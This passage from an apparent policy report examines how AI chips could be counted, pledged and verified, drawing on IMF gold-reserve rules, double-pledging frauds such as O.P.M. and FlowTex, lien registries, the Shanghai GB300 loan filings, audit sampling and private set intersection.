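In a gold swap, a central bank exchanges gold for cash and commits to buying the same quantity back later. It can also lend gold at interest to a bullion bank, which trades in precious metals. The IMF (2001) observed that in such transactions legal ownership changes but the original owner keeps the risk that the price will move, so the same gold could be counted twice.

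*Treatment of Gold Swaps and Gold Deposits (Loans)* (Takeda, 2006), a paper for an IMF expert group, explains how the same gold can be counted twice. Suppose central bank A lends 10 tonnes of gold to a bullion bank and continues to list them in its reserves. The bullion bank sells the gold to central bank B, which lists it too. The two central banks now together report 20 tonnes, but only 10 exist.

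If the borrower that sold the gold had been another central bank, it should have recorded minus 10 tonnes, and the three entries would have added up to 10 tonnes. A bullion bank doesn't report official reserves, so its entry is missing. Even if nobody resells the gold, a central bank can overstate its reserves by counting both the gold it has swapped and the cash it received.

Takeda proposed that central banks exclude swapped gold from their reserves, and also exclude lent gold unless they could get it back on demand. Most members of the IMF expert group preferred to keep swapped gold in reserves, although they agreed that it could be counted twice. The IMF's manual then allowed either treatment for swaps.

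Sheridan, Cotto and colleagues found in *Treatment of Securities Under Reverse Transactions in Reserve Assets* that most countries had chosen the option that gave the higher figure. Of the 29 economies that reported swaps, loans or similar transactions in gold or securities in March 2022, 24 still counted the assets in their reserves. These assets made up 10.6% of the reserves on average, and 36.5% in Portugal.

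The IMF is now removing that option. *Functional Categories in External Accounts*, a draft chapter for its next manual, requires a central bank to take swapped or lent gold out of its reserves if the gold is not readily available. The party that received the gold in a swap doesn't add it to its own reserves either, so the gold may temporarily be in nobody's reserves. That makes sense for a measure of what each country could spend in a crisis, but it would be a serious gap in a census of gold bars.

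Several of the IMF's other rules could apply to chips with little change. Its *International Reserves and Foreign Currency Liquidity* guidelines require that reserve assets "actually exist", so a country can't count an unused line of credit. The same test would exclude chips on order. The guidelines also bar "window dressing", in which another institution transfers assets to the central bank just before the reporting date and takes them back soon afterwards. A company could similarly move servers between its sites to have them counted twice if inspectors visited the sites on different days.

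The minus entry could help count sublet chips correctly. If each company reported the chips it owned or rented from others, then deducted those it rented out, the special-purpose company and the cloud company in Malaysia would each report zero and the developer would report 10,000. The total would be right however many times the chips were sublet. But it would fall to zero if the developer was abroad and had no duty to report, just as the gold count is wrong when a bullion bank stays outside the system.

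Leased chips also differ from borrowed gold in other ways. A bullion bank may sell the gold it borrows because it owes a quantity of gold, while a company that leases servers normally has to return those same servers and has no right to sell them. Two owners would therefore rarely list the same leased chip unless someone had broken a contract. Chips are also in use every day, whereas gold in reserves is held in case of need. A test of ready availability would assign a leased chip to its tenant, which would not help a lender who wanted to know who owned it.

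The IMF's experience also helps more with definitions than with verification. Countries' own authorities supply its reserve figures, and better definitions don't help it check whether the gold is in the vault.

### Which rule suits which purpose

For export control, the user matters most, because a company can rent a chip that it could not lawfully import. BIS presented its November 2026 rule as a way to bring controls on remote access closer to those on physical shipments. The rule applies no matter how many intermediaries the restricted company rents through.

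A count made at shipment will not be enough. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that if a foreign data center later begins to provide restricted access with chips it already has, the party responsible needs a new authorisation. Location also matters, because the same rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Malaysia and four other countries, with an exception for qualifying American companies, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

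The rule can still miss chips that a company rents in several places. The limit of 12 million TPP applies to one data center or to "linked" data centers, which share resources or workloads. A Chinese company that rented 700 H100s in each of three unlinked data centers would have about 11 million TPP at each, below the limit, and 33 million in total. BIS can require a licence anyway by notifying the supplier, but it would first have to learn of all three contracts. The licence requirement also exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose what social media users see, according to The Vanguard USA, so whether a chip counts can depend on the software it runs.

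A lender should count only the chips to which the borrower holds title. Chips that the borrower leases from someone else don't count, however much it earns from them. The lender must also deduct earlier claims on the chips. If chips worth $300 million already secure a $200 million loan, a second lender can rely on at most $100 million of their value, and on less if the chips lose value faster than the borrower repays the first loan. The IMF's guidelines have a similar rule for pledged reserves, which countries deduct only up to the value of the pledge.

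Counting chips by location works best for a treaty limit. A chip can be in only one country at a time, and the government there can admit inspectors no matter who owns or rents the hardware. States would need a common reporting date and a rule for chips in transit. For example, the exporting state could keep each chip on its register until the importing state confirmed its arrival by serial number. States would also have to decide who declares chips on ships or in SpaceX's planned orbital data centers.

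Counting by location would not stop a state from renting computing power abroad. The rented chips would count towards the host country's limit if it is in the treaty, and towards no limit otherwise. Each state could therefore list the foreign computing power that its government and companies rent alongside its own stock, without adding it to the total. The IMF already handles some reserve items this way, as memorandum entries.

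## Can lenders and lien registries tell when a chip is pledged twice?

In double pledging, a borrower pledges the same asset to two lenders and lets each believe it has the first claim. This is fraud because the borrower hides the other loan. Borrowing twice against one asset is lawful if every lender knows about it, and a lender may accept a second lien in return for more interest.

Suppose servers worth $30 million secure two loans of $25 million each, and the borrower defaults. The lender with the first claim recovers its full $25 million, and the other gets at most $5 million. A lien search should prevent this because the earlier lien should appear and prompt questions, according to the law firm Manatt's *MFS’s Collapse Refuels Double-Pledging Concerns Within the Private Credit Industry* (2026). Manatt thinks double pledging is most often a careless mistake by the borrower.

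### How both lenders' checks can pass

Suppose a cloud company has two special-purpose companies, North and South. North pledges 1,000 servers to bank A, and South pledges 1,000 servers to bank B. The building holds only 1,500 servers, and 500 of them are on both lists. Each bank's inspector picks 100 servers from that bank's list and finds every one. Both inspections would pass even if each inspector checked all 1,000 servers on the list.

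ABF Journal's *Preventing Double-Pledging Fraud* describes this weakness in consumer lending. Its authors work for LCG Advisors, which sells collateral examinations and so has an interest in recommending more of them, but their explanation is convincing. Each lender's examiner looks only at the special-purpose company that owes that lender money. One dishonest employee with access to the collateral lists may be enough to put the same asset on two lists. The company's financial statements may show nothing wrong, because the duplicate may appear only in the reports that lenders use to decide how much to lend.

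The two banks could catch the fraud by comparing their records. Each of the 500 shared servers has a one-in-ten chance of being in each inspector's sample, so it has a one-in-a-hundred chance of being in both. Comparing the samples should produce about five matches, and the chance of finding none is below 1%. If only 50 servers were on both lists, the comparison would miss the fraud about 60% of the time. Comparing the full lists by serial number would find every duplicate without another visit.

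Lenders are often reluctant to compare their lists of collateral with each other. ABF Journal attributes this to confidentiality and competition, and proposes shared registries of collateral or joint examinations of all of a borrower's special-purpose companies. A neutral firm could also compare the lists and report only the duplicates, so that neither lender would see the rest of the other's business.

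### MFS, First Brands and Tricolor

Market Financial Solutions (MFS) was a British company that made short-term loans secured on property. It borrowed the money from other lenders, pledging its property loans as collateral. According to the law firm CMS (2026), one of its largest lenders found irregularities in November 2025 and blocked many transactions, then froze all accounts in early January. On 25 February 2026 a court appointed administrators to run the insolvent company on behalf of its creditors. Two creditors, Zircon Bridging and Amber Bridging, had applied for the appointment, alleging fraud and possible double pledging. Both have since gone into administration.

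The law firm Manatt puts the alleged shortfall in collateral at about £930 million, on loans of £1.16 billion. That would leave about £230 million of collateral, or about 20 pence for each pound lent. These figures do not come from the administrators' work.

England's public register of land and mortgages would not have shown whether MFS had pledged the same mortgage twice. CMS explains that a lender can ask the Land Registry for a list of the properties mortgaged to a company such as MFS, but the list does not show whether the company has pledged those mortgages to anyone else. MFS's lenders had claims on the loans it had made, which were in turn secured on the houses.

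Even those claims could be weak. A lender normally takes its claim on a property loan by assignment, a transfer of rights under a contract. CMS says the formalities of assigning a short-term loan are often still incomplete when the property owner repays it. An incomplete assignment can lose to a later, completed one if the later lender acted honestly. CMS suggests that lenders ask property owners in writing whether anyone else has notified them of a claim.

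Chip lenders have a similar problem because they rely heavily on customers' payments. A borrower could promise the payments under one customer contract to two lenders without pledging any server twice. Neither counting the servers nor checking a perfect registry of chips would reveal this, but asking the customer who else had claimed its payments might.

Two American companies that went bankrupt in 2025 allegedly pledged the same collateral more than once. According to Manatt, an indictment alleges that the car-parts supplier First Brands pledged collateral two or three times, falsified invoices and hid large debts from investors. Tricolor, a car dealer that lent to buyers with poor credit, allegedly pledged collateral twice and altered the collateral's description to meet investors' requirements.

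Manatt finds it puzzling that anyone can pledge a vehicle twice, since state offices record liens on each one. This may be possible partly because a company like Tricolor borrows against its customers' car loans. The record for a car would normally name the dealer as lender, not the dealer's own bank.

### O.P.M. and the same computer leases

Myron Goodman and Mordecai Weissman founded O.P.M. Leasing Services in New York in 1970. Its business was much like today's chip leasing. It bought computers, mostly from IBM, and leased them to large companies. It borrowed the money for a computer by pledging the machine and the customer's rent to a lender, who cared mainly about the customer's credit.

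The business lost money, and O.P.M. covered the losses by borrowing repeatedly against the same computers and leases. Later it forged leases, mostly in the name of Rockwell International, an aerospace company that was one of its main customers. By the time O.P.M. went bankrupt in March 1981, it had obtained more than $200 million by fraud.

O.P.M. could mislead lenders and auditors for so long because the evidence they relied on came through O.P.M. They saw leases with convincing signatures, and Rockwell did have many O.P.M. computers. O.P.M. also used new loans to make payments on old ones, so lenders had no missed payments to investigate. In 1980, John Clifton, an accountant at O.P.M., worked out what was happening and alerted the company's outside lawyers, but lending continued for months. The scheme collapsed in early 1981, when checks with Rockwell showed that its records did not match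 the leases lenders were financing. Goodman and Weissman pleaded guilty and went to prison.

The case shows a weakness in the customer confirmations that CoreWeave's May 2026 loan agreement sometimes requires. A lender is safer if the customer sends it the confirmation directly, with serial numbers, than if the borrower forwards an email.

### FlowTex and the missing drilling machines

FlowTex, a company near Karlsruhe, Germany, used drilling machines that lay pipes and cables under roads without trenches. In the 1990s, leasing firms bought these machines and leased them to FlowTex in sale-and-leaseback deals. More than 3,000 machines existed on paper, but fewer than 300 were real. FlowTex paid the rent on the missing machines with money from selling more nonexistent ones.

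Visitors saw drilling machines, but FlowTex's staff moved them between sites and changed their serial-number plates so that one machine could stand in for several. It was plausible that the rest were in use on building sites elsewhere. The accounting firm KPMG approved FlowTex's accounts and later paid a settlement.

A criminal investigation ended the scheme in February 2000 with the arrest of its leaders, Manfred Schmider and Klaus Kleiser, who both went to prison. Creditors then sued the state of Baden-Württemberg, arguing that tax officials had known enough to stop the fraud years earlier, but the creditors lost.

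Comparing the lenders' lists would probably have caught O.P.M.'s repeated borrowing against the same computers, but not FlowTex's invented machines, because each had its own serial number. If a borrower can relabel its servers, two banks may lend against the same hardware and find no duplicates when they compare lists.

### What a lien search in the United States finds

An American lender usually protects its lien on equipment by filing a short public notice called a financing statement. Article 9 of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law that every US state has adopted in some form, requires the notice to name the debtor and the lender and to indicate the collateral. That indication can be as broad as "all assets", and the lender need not give serial numbers, the number of servers or their location.

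The lender normally files a notice of its claim in the state where the borrower is incorporated, and the filing office indexes the notice by the borrower's name. A bank therefore can't look up a server's serial number to see who has a claim on it, even if an earlier lender attached a list of serial numbers to its notice. It has to search under the name of every company that might have pledged the server.

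Searching by name works well against a simple fraud. If North pledged the same servers to both banks, bank B would find bank A's notice under North's name. By law, the first lender to file generally has the first claim, so lenders have a reason to file quickly. Bank B can file its own notice, search again, and lend only if nobody else is ahead of it.

In the earlier example, though, South made the other pledge. A search under South's name would not find bank A's notice against North. Bank B could be worse off than second in line, because a borrower can normally give a lien only on property in which it has rights. If North has title to the 500 shared servers, bank B may have no claim on them.

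Sales between related companies can also hide a lien. A lien usually survives a sale that the lender did not approve, and the old notice can remain effective even though it names the seller. If CoreWeave sold servers to the subsidiary that borrows under its May loan, a search under the subsidiary's name would miss any earlier lien on them, so the required search on the parent is sensible.

Leases may not appear in lien filings. A fund that leases its servers to a cloud company does not have to file anything to keep its title, although many owners file a notice as a precaution. After a sale and leaseback, a clean lien search could therefore wrongly suggest that the seller still owns the servers, as could its old invoices.

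A registry search can also miss a recent loan. A lender that finances the purchase of new equipment can often take priority over earlier lenders if it files within 20 days of delivery, so a bank that searches on the tenth day may find nothing and later learn that another lender is ahead of it.

### The aircraft registry

Some registers index goods by serial number. Australia's, for example, lets a buyer check a used car for debts by entering its vehicle identification number. The closest model for valuable equipment that crosses borders is the international aircraft registry under the Cape Town Convention, a 2001 treaty on claims in mobile equipment.

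A company in Ireland runs the electronic registry. Anyone can search for an airframe, aircraft engine or helicopter by its manufacturer, model and serial number. The search returns the interests that lenders and others have registered in that object, regardless of the debtor's name or the object's location.

Under the convention, a registered interest generally outranks any interest registered later or not at all. A lender that doesn't register risks losing priority, even to a rival that knew about its claim. The convention also covers leases, so an owner who leases out an aircraft has the same reason to register. Both parties must consent to a registration, which makes it harder for strangers to file false claims.

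If North and South pledged the same aircraft, bank B would find bank A's interest by searching for the aircraft's serial number, even if it had never heard of North.

The registry doesn't establish that an aircraft exists or who is flying it. Airliners have other records for that, including national registers and maintenance logs, but servers have no equivalent of either. An object-based registry of servers would stop a borrower from openly using one serial number twice, but it wouldn't stop someone from registering servers that were never built.

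### Would a chip registry list chips, servers or racks?

The Cape Town Convention allows for further protocols on other kinds of high-value mobile equipment, as long as each item is uniquely identifiable. States adopted one for mining, farming and construction machines in 2019. A protocol for AI hardware would first have to decide what counts as an item. The 10,000 chips in Malaysia could produce very different numbers of entries:

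| Registered object | Entries for 10,000 chips | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Chip | 10,000 | Every replacement needs a new entry |
| Eight-chip server | 1,250 | Staff can move chips to another server |
| 72-chip rack | 139 | Staff can replace parts while the rack keeps its number |

A registry of racks would be cheapest to run and would match the serial numbers that CoreWeave sends its lenders. But most of a rack's value comes from its chips, and technicians replace parts that fail. If bank A has a lien on a rack, the borrower could move half the chips to a new rack and pledge that rack to bank B. The registry would correctly show two racks and two lenders, but each bank would think it had 72 chips.

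Aircraft engines raise the same question, because airlines move them between aircraft. The aircraft protocol treats a large engine as separate from the aircraft, so fitting it to a different one does not change who owns it or has a claim on it. An equivalent rule for chips would let a lender keep its claim when someone moves the chips to another rack. American law already partly does this, since a lien on a part can survive when someone installs the part in a larger machine. But one lender could then have a claim on the chips and another on the rack, and a search for the rack alone might miss the claim on the chips.

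A workable compromise would be to register each server or rack with a list of the chips inside. Lenders would deal with 139 entries instead of 10,000, and the registry's software would alert both lenders if a chip appeared under two racks. The borrower would have to update the list after repairs. Lenders would also need a way to read the chips' identifiers electronically, because physical plates can be swapped, as FlowTex's staff could do with hand tools.

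The registry would also need a legal rule that gives registered claims priority over unregistered ones. Without one, a lender that already trusts its borrower would have little reason to pay for registration or reveal its business. The registry would still omit chips that a company bought with its own money and never pledged or leased, so it would not be a census like the treaty registers that researchers have proposed.

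### The Shanghai filings

In November 2026, journalists found restricted chips in China through loan records. Bloomberg had reviewed filings about a 96 million yuan loan from Shanghai Innovation Bank to Shanghai Shuoyao, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang*. The borrower had offered Nvidia hardware at a Shanghai data center as collateral, and the filings gave a serial number.

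Bloomberg entered that number in a public warranty database, which listed the maker as Gigabyte Technology, a Taiwanese company that builds servers and racks around Nvidia's chips. The model name matched a GB300 NVL72, Nvidia's 72-chip rack. It is illegal to ship Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China without a US licence. The rack can weigh more than 1,500 kilograms, and Nvidia's Jensen Huang once said such systems were too big to smuggle.

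Gigabyte declined to tell Bloomberg who had bought the rack. Three days after Bloomberg published its findings on 27 November, Gigabyte said it had traced the equipment to a shipment it made to a Malaysian customer in late 2025, according to The Straits Times' *Taiwan's Gigabyte traces AI servers reportedly found in China to Malaysian customer*. Gigabyte did not name the customer. It said that the equipment should not have been in Shanghai and that it did not know how it got there.

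Gigabyte said the rack had left Taiwan lawfully as a sample unit, with the required export permits and the buyer's signed agreement not to resell it to restricted destinations. The Rakyat Post's *Banned Nvidia Chips Found In China Came Through Malaysia* reports that Gigabyte asked the customer to explain and promised to stop supplying the customer if it had broken the agreement. The article also says Malaysia lacks specific laws against physically re-exporting such chips. Gigabyte said the buyer was not among the firms that the United States had just blacklisted, according to Newsbricks' *Gigabyte AI Server With 72 Nvidia Chips Found in China* (2026), so checking the buyer against that list would not have stopped the sale.

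The loan was oddly large. It was worth about $14 million, according to NDTV Profit, or $194,000 for each of the 72 chips, far more per chip than such racks have usually cost outside China. The bank may have taken other collateral as well, or the borrower may have paid a steep premium for smuggled hardware.

Other loan records from the same data center were less precise. When Shanghai Kezhan borrowed 90 million yuan in late 2025, it described a server with Nvidia's GB200 chips and listed 32 servers with H200 chips, an older restricted model. The documents gave no serial numbers for the H200 servers, which made them harder to trace, according to The Straits Times. Shanghai Innovation Bank also lent 200 million yuan to Shanghai Longjie, whose servers contained restricted Nvidia Hopper chips. Super Micro and Dell built those servers, and it is unclear whether the US approved the shipments.

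Bloomberg links several of these companies to people around Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company under US investigation, but has no evidence that Megaspeed itself sent hardware to the site. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. Shanghai Shuoyao says it is one of Megaspeed's service providers and that their relationship is ordinary business. Government investigations of Megaspeed had led to no charges by early December, according to The Business Times' *How did Nvidia omit and deflect on Megaspeed for a year?*.

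Reuters found a larger but vaguer set of records in a Chinese central-bank registry of equipment that secures loans and other financing. Its report, carried by The Straits Times as *Alice Huang-linked firms listed US$270 million in AI servers in China*, covers up to 764 AI servers and modules. Most of the servers appear in leasing arrangements for one company, Century Litong, which raised financing against up to 512 of them between May and December 2024.

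These records are much weaker evidence of smuggling than a serial number. One entry describes 128 servers with 1,024 chips and computing power of "989 PFLOPs" (quadrillion operations a second). That is close to the peak speed of 1,024 H100s at 16 bits, about 1,013 PFLOPs, but 1,024 H800s would have the same peak speed. Nvidia designed the H800 for China, with slower connections between chips, and could lawfully sell it there until October 2023. Reuters says the records don't establish that the servers contained banned chips, or how and when they entered the country.

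The records don't give a reliable count either. Another arrangement also covers 128 servers, at about $445,000 each, close to the maximum of $450,000 each in the entry above. These could be two batches of a standard size or one batch that appears in two financing arrangements. Serial numbers would have let a reader tell which within minutes. Refinancing could lawfully put the same batch in two entries, and Reuters does not allege double pledging, but it warns that the dollar values may not represent distinct purchases.

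The GB300 rack shows why a collateral record can reveal hardware that is missing from export declarations. The rack's export papers ended with a lawful delivery to Malaysia. Whoever moved it to Shanghai had good reason to hide that, but the bank needed to describe its collateral well enough to claim it if the borrower defaulted.

A customs document from May 2025 suggests that people may describe the same goods differently to different readers. It listed $11 million of equipment flown from Malaysia to Shanghai for Shanghai Kezhan as "storage chassis", the casings for storage servers. Bloomberg noted that the customs code was for computing servers. The price of $264,108 per unit was far too high for a casing, but normal for a server with Hopper chips. Bloomberg did not match this shipment to the servers in Kezhan's loan papers, so the contents remain uncertain.

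Investigators can use loan records in this way only when someone has borrowed against the hardware. They also need the maker's help, because the warranty database identified Gigabyte but not its customer. Now that a rack has been exposed through its serial number, borrowers with something to hide may ask lenders to leave the numbers out of their filings. A lender that agrees will find it harder to prove which rack it is entitled to seize.

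## How does an auditor count chips that someone else holds?

The special-purpose company that owns the 10,000 chips in Malaysia may have no employees, so its auditor has to ask the cloud company that operates the chips and the host that guards them, or inspect the chips in person. Auditors already face this problem when a company keeps goods in someone else's warehouse. The PCAOB's *AS 2510* contains the American rules for this situation, and ISA 501 contains the international ones. New Zealand's External Reporting Board (XRB) publishes a local version of ISA 501, *ISA (NZ) 501* (2011).

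Both standards cover inventory, which mainly means goods a company holds for sale. A server maker's unsold servers are inventory, but the same servers in a cloud company's data center are equipment. The rules on attending a count therefore don't automatically apply to most working AI chips. An auditor can still follow the same steps, and export inspectors would need most of them too. The PCAOB describes its inventory rules as some of its oldest and has been considering changing them to reflect newer ways of tracking stock.

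### The steps in order

1. Fix a date. Every party reports the chips it held at midnight on 31 December, for example.
2. Collect a list of items from every party, with serial numbers.
3. Stop all movements until the count is over, or log each one.
4. Count the chips, or a random sample of them.
5. Test that the items are genuine.
6. Write to the custodians and lenders, and get their answers directly.
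7. Reconcile the lists, the count and the answers, and investigate every difference.

If the count happens after the declared date, the auditor has to work backwards to the stock on that date. Suppose inspectors find 9,950 chips on 10 January, and the company produces a dispatch note dated 5 January for 50 chips. The year-end stock was 10,000 if the note is genuine and 9,950 if it is false. XRB therefore requires auditors to check the changes between the two dates as well as the count.

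Most of the lists come from parties with an interest in the result. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026), a report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, proposes that companies upload documents before an inspection, including the export licence, a list of serial numbers, a map of the racks and the delivery logs. If one company wrote all of these, they can be consistent with one another and still be false.

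Sales records from chipmakers and server makers are more independent. Scher and colleagues propose that governments collect several years of these records from chipmakers such as Nvidia and AMD and server makers such as Dell and Supermicro. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) argues that a census based on makers' records could easily reach very high coverage, because a fairly small number of multinational companies hold most of the chips and export rules already require them to keep records. That seems optimistic for resold or smuggled chips. For example, Gigabyte's records would have placed its GB300 rack in Malaysia when it was in Shanghai.

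A server that changes rooms during a count can be counted twice or missed. A warehouse can close for a day to prevent this, but a data center may need to replace failed parts at any hour. XRB suggests that auditors copy the movement records at the time of the count so they can check the company's accounts against them later.

An auditor who isn't satisfied with a company's own counting must make or watch some physical counts. The PCAOB does not accept tests of the accounting records alone. XRB recommends checking from the list to the floor and from the floor to the list. An inspector who picks a server on the floor and can't find it on the list has discovered undeclared hardware. This check covers only the rooms the inspector can enter, so it can't reveal a second data center.

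The inspector also needs to know what is inside the machines. The International Atomic Energy Agency's glossary for nuclear inspections (IAEA, 2022) distinguishes several kinds of defect, including gross defects, where all or most of the declared material is missing from an item, and partial defects, where some of it is still there. A rack with no chips would be a gross defect, and a rack with 60 chips instead of 72 would be a partial one. An inspector who only reads the number on the outside of the rack would miss both. Opening the rack reveals empty slots, but detecting a convincing dummy may require an electronic identity check.

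Small differences are normal when the auditor reconciles the evidence. Suppose inspectors find 9,952 of the 10,000 chips. The manufacturer confirms it has 30 for repair, and 12 are in a storeroom, which leaves six unexplained. Six missing chips may not matter much to a lender, but if all six disappeared from a locked room, the auditor has reason to doubt the company's controls and check more of the stock.

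### What a custodian's confirmation proves

Under AS 2510, an auditor would ordinarily ask the Malaysian host for a confirmation, which is a written statement of what it holds. When goods held by a custodian are a large share of a company's assets, the auditor should also do at least one further check, such as watching a count, getting another accountant's report on the custodian's controls, or checking with lenders if the company has pledged the warehouse receipts.

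The PCAOB's *AS 2310* governs how auditors ask for confirmations. The auditor must choose the items to confirm, send the request directly to the outside party and receive the reply directly. If the reply goes to anyone else, the auditor should ask the sender to resend it to the auditor, and an oral reply counts as no reply. The emails that CoreWeave's lenders accept from its customers would not meet this standard if they came through CoreWeave.

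The wording of the request also matters. If an auditor writes, "Please confirm that you hold 139 racks for this company," a busy employee might agree without checking. A blank form instead asks the host to fill in the number of racks and their serial numbers. The PCAOB considers blank forms potentially more reliable but warns that fewer people may return them. Requests that ask for a reply only if something is wrong are the weakest, because silence could mean that the host agrees or that nobody opened the letter.

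A reliable answer from the host would be good evidence that the racks were in its building on the given date. It would be poor evidence of who owned them. The host's contract is with the cloud company, and it may never have heard of the special-purpose company. Each party knows only part of what the auditor needs:

| Party | What it can usually confirm | What it may not know |
|---|---|---|
| Data center host | Which racks are in the building and which customer brought them | Who has title, and what is inside a closed server |
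| Cloud company | Which chips it operates and from whom it leases them | Whether the owner has pledged them |
| AI developer | How much computing power it received | Which machines supplied it |
| Lender | Which assets the borrower pledged to it | Whether the assets exist, or another lender has a claim |
| Server maker | Which serial numbers it sold and to whom | Where the machines are now |

The host could also confirm the same servers to two auditors without lying. In the earlier example, North and South pledged some of the same servers to different banks. If the host has one contract with their parent company, it may not know which subsidiary is supposed to own which server. Each auditor should ask the host whether anyone else has claimed those servers or asked about them.

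The PCAOB tells auditors to consider whether an outside party has a reason to give a false answer. A host in the same group as the cloud company would therefore be a poor choice to confirm a count. If an auditor doubts a custodian, XRB suggests attending its count or asking other parties, such as lenders. When SpaceX leases chips and keeps them in its own data centers, there is no separate host, so the chips' owner would probably have to send its own inspectors, if the lease allows it.

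### How many chips to check

If finding and reading each serial number took two minutes, one person would need more than eight working weeks to check all 10,000 chips by hand. A random sample can be enough, but the sample size needed depends on how many missing chips the inspector is willing to overlook.

Let N be the number of chips on the list, d the number that are missing, and n the number in the sample. Each missing chip has a chance of 1 − n/N of staying out of the sample. The chance that all d stay out, so that the inspector notices nothing, is about:

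(1 − n/N)^d

To have a 95% chance of picking at least one missing chip, the inspector needs this to be 5%. Solving for n gives N × (1 − 0.05^(1/d)), which is the formula the IAEA uses for nuclear material, with 5% as the chance of failure. It slightly overstates the sample, because it treats the missing chips as independent of one another. In fact, each missing chip that stays out of the sample takes up one of the unchecked places, so the next one is slightly more likely to be picked. A small correction gives a better estimate:

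n ≈ (1 − 0.05^(1/d)) × (N − (d − 1)/2)

For a list of 10,000 chips, the results are:

| Missing chips | Sample needed for a 95% chance of picking at least one |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 29 |
| 100 | 294 |
| 10 | 2,588 |
| 1 | 9,500 |

The sample size an auditor needs depends much more on the fraction of chips missing than on the size of the list. If 1% of a million chips were missing, a random sample of about 299 would have a 95% chance of including at least one missing chip, and a list of 10,000 would need almost the same number. An auditor can therefore catch a large fraud by checking relatively few chips, but needs to check many more to catch a small theft.

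An inspector who checks 294 of 10,000 chips and finds them all can say that a shortage of 100 or more would probably have come to light. This doesn't prove that all 10,000 exist, because if 50 were missing, there would still be more than a one-in-five chance that the inspector would see nothing wrong.

The IAEA sets d at the number of items someone would have to tamper with to obtain a dangerous quantity of material. A treaty on AI chips would need a similar decision. Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, a group of more than 16 H100s must be declared, so even 17 missing chips could matter. An auditor would have to sample about 1,600 chips out of 10,000 to have a 95% chance of detecting that 17 were missing. The IAEA commonly aims for a lower chance of detection, at 20%, 50% or 90%. For a 90% chance of detecting that 100 were missing from the same 10,000, the auditor would need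 to sample about 228.

These figures assume that the inspector always recognises a bad item. Suppose 100 chips are dummies and the inspector spots a dummy only half the time. A sample of 294 then has about a 77% chance of exposing the fraud. If the inspector spots one dummy in ten, the chance falls to about 25%. Spending longer on each chip may be better than checking more of them.

The sample must also be random and spread across many racks. If two whole racks out of 139 were missing, an auditor who checked all 72 chips in each of five racks (360 chips) would have only about a 7% chance of picking either missing rack. It makes more sense to count every rack, which takes minutes on foot, then check a few chips in each of many racks. The IAEA also plans in two stages when items come in containers, such as fuel assemblies in baskets.

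Random selection fails if the host keeps some rooms closed. Suppose 1,000 of the 10,000 chips are in a locked cage that the host won't open, citing a customer's confidentiality. A sample from the other 9,000 gives no information about the cage. XRB does not accept general inconvenience as a reason to skip a count. An auditor who can't get enough evidence in some other way has to qualify the audit opinion or decline to give one.

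### Why samples miss chips on two lists

Sampling makes it harder to find a chip that appears on two lists than one that is missing, because both inspectors have to pick the same chip, while a single inspector can find a missing chip by looking for it once.

Suppose two lenders each have a list of 10,000 chips, and 1,000 chips appear on both. Each lender's inspector checks 500 at random. A shared chip has a one-in-20 chance of being in each sample, so its chance of being in both is one in 400. The expected number of matches is 1,000 ÷ 400 = 2.5, and the chance of no match is about 8%.

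Those odds are good only because the fraud covers a tenth of each list. If only 100 chips were on both lists, the expected number of matches would fall to 0.25, and the inspectors would find none about 78% of the time. A sample of 294 chips from each list would have only about an 8% chance of revealing any of the 100 shared chips, even though a sample of that size has a 95% chance of including at least one of 100 missing chips. To raise the 8% to 95%, each inspector would have to check about 1,700 chips.

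Even one complete list makes a big difference. If an auditor compares a sample of 294 entries from the first lender's list with the second lender's full list, the chance of finding at least one of the 100 duplicates is again 95%. Comparing the two full lists finds all 100, if the lenders can overcome their worries about confidentiality.

### Comparing lists without revealing them

Most banks could have a neutral firm compare their lists, but rival states, or cloud companies that compete for customers, may not agree on a firm to trust with a full list of their hardware.

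The two parties could exchange hashes instead, but this would not fully hide their serial numbers. A hash function converts any text into a fixed-length string that looks random. The same serial number always gives the same hash, so the parties can look for matches, and nobody can run the function backwards. However, someone can guess serial numbers, hash each guess and check whether the result is on the other party's list.

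Hashed serial numbers are easy to guess because there are so few possible values. A 13-digit number has 10 trillion. A modern graphics card can compute roughly 20 billion hashes a second with SHA-256, a common hash function, so it could try them all in about eight minutes. It would need far less time if the numbers followed a pattern, such as a code for the factory and week followed by a running count. A company that owns some of the same chips could work out the pattern from their serial numbers.

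Adding a secret password to every serial number before hashing it would keep outsiders from guessing the serial numbers, but the two parties could still guess each other's, because both need the password to produce matching hashes.

Cryptographers have a better solution, private set intersection, which lets two parties find the items that their lists have in common without revealing the others. One version works like this for banks A and B:

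1. Each bank hashes its serial numbers and treats each hash as a number.
2. Bank A raises its numbers to a secret power, a, and sends the results to bank B. Bank B raises them to its own secret power, b, and returns them in the same order.
3. Bank B raises the numbers from its own list to the power b and sends them to bank A, which raises them to the power a.
4. Bank A looks for matches between the two sets of results.

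A serial number on both lists gives the same final result, because raising a number to the power a and then b is the same as raising it to b and then a. The banks keep only the remainder after dividing by a very large number, so that nobody can work out the secret powers.

For example, suppose a server's hash is 7, bank A's secret power is 3, bank B's is 5, and both banks keep only the remainder after division by 23. Bank A calculates 7³, which leaves 21, and bank B then calculates 21⁵, which leaves 14. If the same server is on bank B's list, bank B calculates 7⁵, which leaves 17, and bank A then calculates 17³, which also leaves 14.

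Guessing no longer works, because neither bank can check a guess against the other's results without the other's secret power. Bank A learns which of its own servers are also on bank B's list. If bank B shuffles the results before returning them, bank A learns only how many servers are on both lists. Each bank can still see how long the other's list is, unless they pad the lists with random entries.

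The mathematics can't ensure that the lists are honest. Bank B could add thousands of guessed serial numbers to find out whether bank A has a claim on them. Limiting the length of each list would help, as would requiring proof from the manufacturer that each entry belongs to a real server. A party could also hide a duplicate by leaving it off its list. Banks have little reason to do that, since each wants to find rival claims, but two states hiding a shared stock might.

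One remedy is for each party to give inspectors a hash of its complete list before the comparison begins, with a long random number added to prevent guessing. The party must then use the same list during inspections. If it omits a chip to avoid a match, inspectors who find that chip on site will see it isn't listed. But comparing serial numbers can't reveal that one machine has two of them, as some of FlowTex's drilling machines did.

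### Borrowed chips

In nuclear inspections, borrowing means temporarily moving material from one facility to another to cover a shortage. The IAEA lists it among the methods a state might use to hide a diversion.

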